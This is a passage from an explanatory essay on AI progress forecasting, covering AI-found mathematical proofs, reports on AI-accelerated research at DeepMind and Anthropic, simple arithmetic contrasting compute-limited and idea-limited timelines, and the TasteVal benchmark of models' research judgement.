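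Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he thought hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than problems that need new insight. That guess about abstraction was reasonable but wrong, at least for problems that somebody has already stated precisely. Developers could not have trained a model on the pattern of an unknown proof, as Rogers fears they do with benchmarks. To find such a proof, the system has to recognise that ideas from one part of mathematics apply in another where nobody had used them that way.

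Whether the systems can form new concepts is a separate question. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Toby Ord as seeing "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so a machine that settles conjectures quickly might use up the existing ones without producing more. The article also mentions that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to find a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. This is weak evidence against AI, because human physicists have been trying for much longer without success.

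The proofs might contain new concepts. Mathematicians are only starting to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they may find an idea in it worth naming and using elsewhere. A computer can confirm that each step follows, but it can't tell whether a lemma in the proof is the start of a new theory. Judging this can take a very long time. In the introduction to his interview *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred system, so an early test of predictions would have rejected the better concept.

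Concept formation is difficult to train as well as to measure. Reinforcement learning works when a program can score an attempt soon after the model makes it, but a new concept may not prove useful for decades. According to Atlantico's *Pour Google Deepmind, l'IA ne possède pas encore ce qu'il faut* (2026), DeepMind researchers doubted in July 2026, before the autumn's results, that current models could take a decisive step that every major scientific discovery requires. That step is abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for something that existing ideas don't explain.

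Patel thinks this gap matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians mostly care about individual problems because solving them may lead to a theory, while AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. His main example is the transformer. Several researchers had already identified attention as a way to handle long sequences, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have combined the known parts two years earlier. If the next architecture is also a new combination of known parts, systems that are good at connecting existing ideas may well find it.

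This argument, and the speed of progress in mathematics, changed Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He still considers the bottleneck partly algorithmic, but he now expects AI to do much of the work of removing it.

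### What Google DeepMind credits for its gains

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development from Google's own models. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration", 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work. It adds that people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

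DeepMind tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and more computing power. This is direct testimony in favour of compute from people who know what went into the model, but it is hard to weigh. "Investment" could include better data or more researchers, and a company has reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report.

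In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said Gemini models were helping to create the next version of themselves. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis, went further in November and credited self-improvement for the recent leap in capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google released several models in those six weeks, so things may have changed. But an executive talking to a newspaper about new products has the opposite incentive to someone writing a safety report.

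Outside evaluators found a clearer effect at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a November report by METR, an evaluation organisation whose staff spent three months inside the company. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that research work done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to compute.

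### How the bottleneck changes a forecast

Someone who thinks compute is the limit can forecast when AGI will arrive from the growth of compute, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation AGI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and divided the gap by the growth in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her premises held up impressively well but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

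The arithmetic is short. If a system needs F times more effective compute, and effective compute grows g times a year, then:

years to wait = ln F / ln g

Suppose, as an invented example, that the system needs 1,000 times more compute. If only physical compute grows, at fourfold a year, the wait is about 5 years. If better methods add a further factor of 3 a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the wait falls to about 2.8 years. The growth rate matters even more for distant targets. For a trillionfold increase, the same change would shorten the wait from about 20 years to 11, so a forecaster who gets the growth rate wrong can easily be off by about a decade.

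Suppose the system needs one idea that nobody has had, and researchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year. The chance that they still haven't found it after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to a half after about 6.6 years. Extra compute helps only insofar as researchers need it for the experiments that lead to the idea.

| Assumption | Wait if compute is the limit | Median wait if one idea is missing |
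|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4 times a year, methods 3 times | 2.8 years | 6.6 years |
| Compute grows only 2 times a year | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |
| AI makes the search for better methods and ideas twice as fast | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

If compute is the limit, each year brings the system visibly closer. But if an idea is missing, the median remaining wait after five years without it is still 6.6 years, and no one could have foreseen the delay from the trend in compute.

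Someone who gives even odds, as Hassabis does, has to combine the two. On the first row's assumptions, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the system exists after 2.8 years, which makes 2.8 years the median, but there is also a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 15 years. A single date doesn't show this risk, so two people could agree on the date and still disagree widely about how likely a long delay is.

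### AI that does the research

The last row of the table depends on how good AI is at research, which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure in *TasteVal*. They wanted to separate a researcher's judgement about experiments from coding ability, so the model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments. There are eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

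They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its cost was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

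A second measure compares only the quality of the final result. It doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because later improvements usually take much more compute than early ones, so a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving in compute. The models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, while their advantage in final quality has grown at the same pace as before.

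This is most relevant if compute is the limit, since a laboratory that needs half the chip time for each experiment can run twice as many. Methods would not necessarily improve twice as fast, however, because the tasks have quick, reliable scores and need only one chip, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of success and test at large scale. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, but it is about the size one would expect if the model's performance depended heavily on clear feedback.

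The results are less informative about the missing idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the submissions by novelty. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published parts. A few changed the structure of a part, which models rarely did before GPT-5.6 Sol, and none contained a newly invented part. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts' submissions also contained no newly invented parts. Of these, 20 per cent tuned a recipe, 72 per cent combined parts and 8 per cent modified one. Forty hours on one chip is evidently too small a test to show who can come up with a new idea.

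TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both tests rely on human opinion about what is worth studying, and that opinion could be wrong.

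Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast. The probability that improving research judgement alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend on their eight small tasks will continue and also apply to frontier research.

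Forecasters still interpret such evidence differently. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Both consider the difference between their probabilities fairly small and agree that even the lower one is high enough to justify serious preparation.
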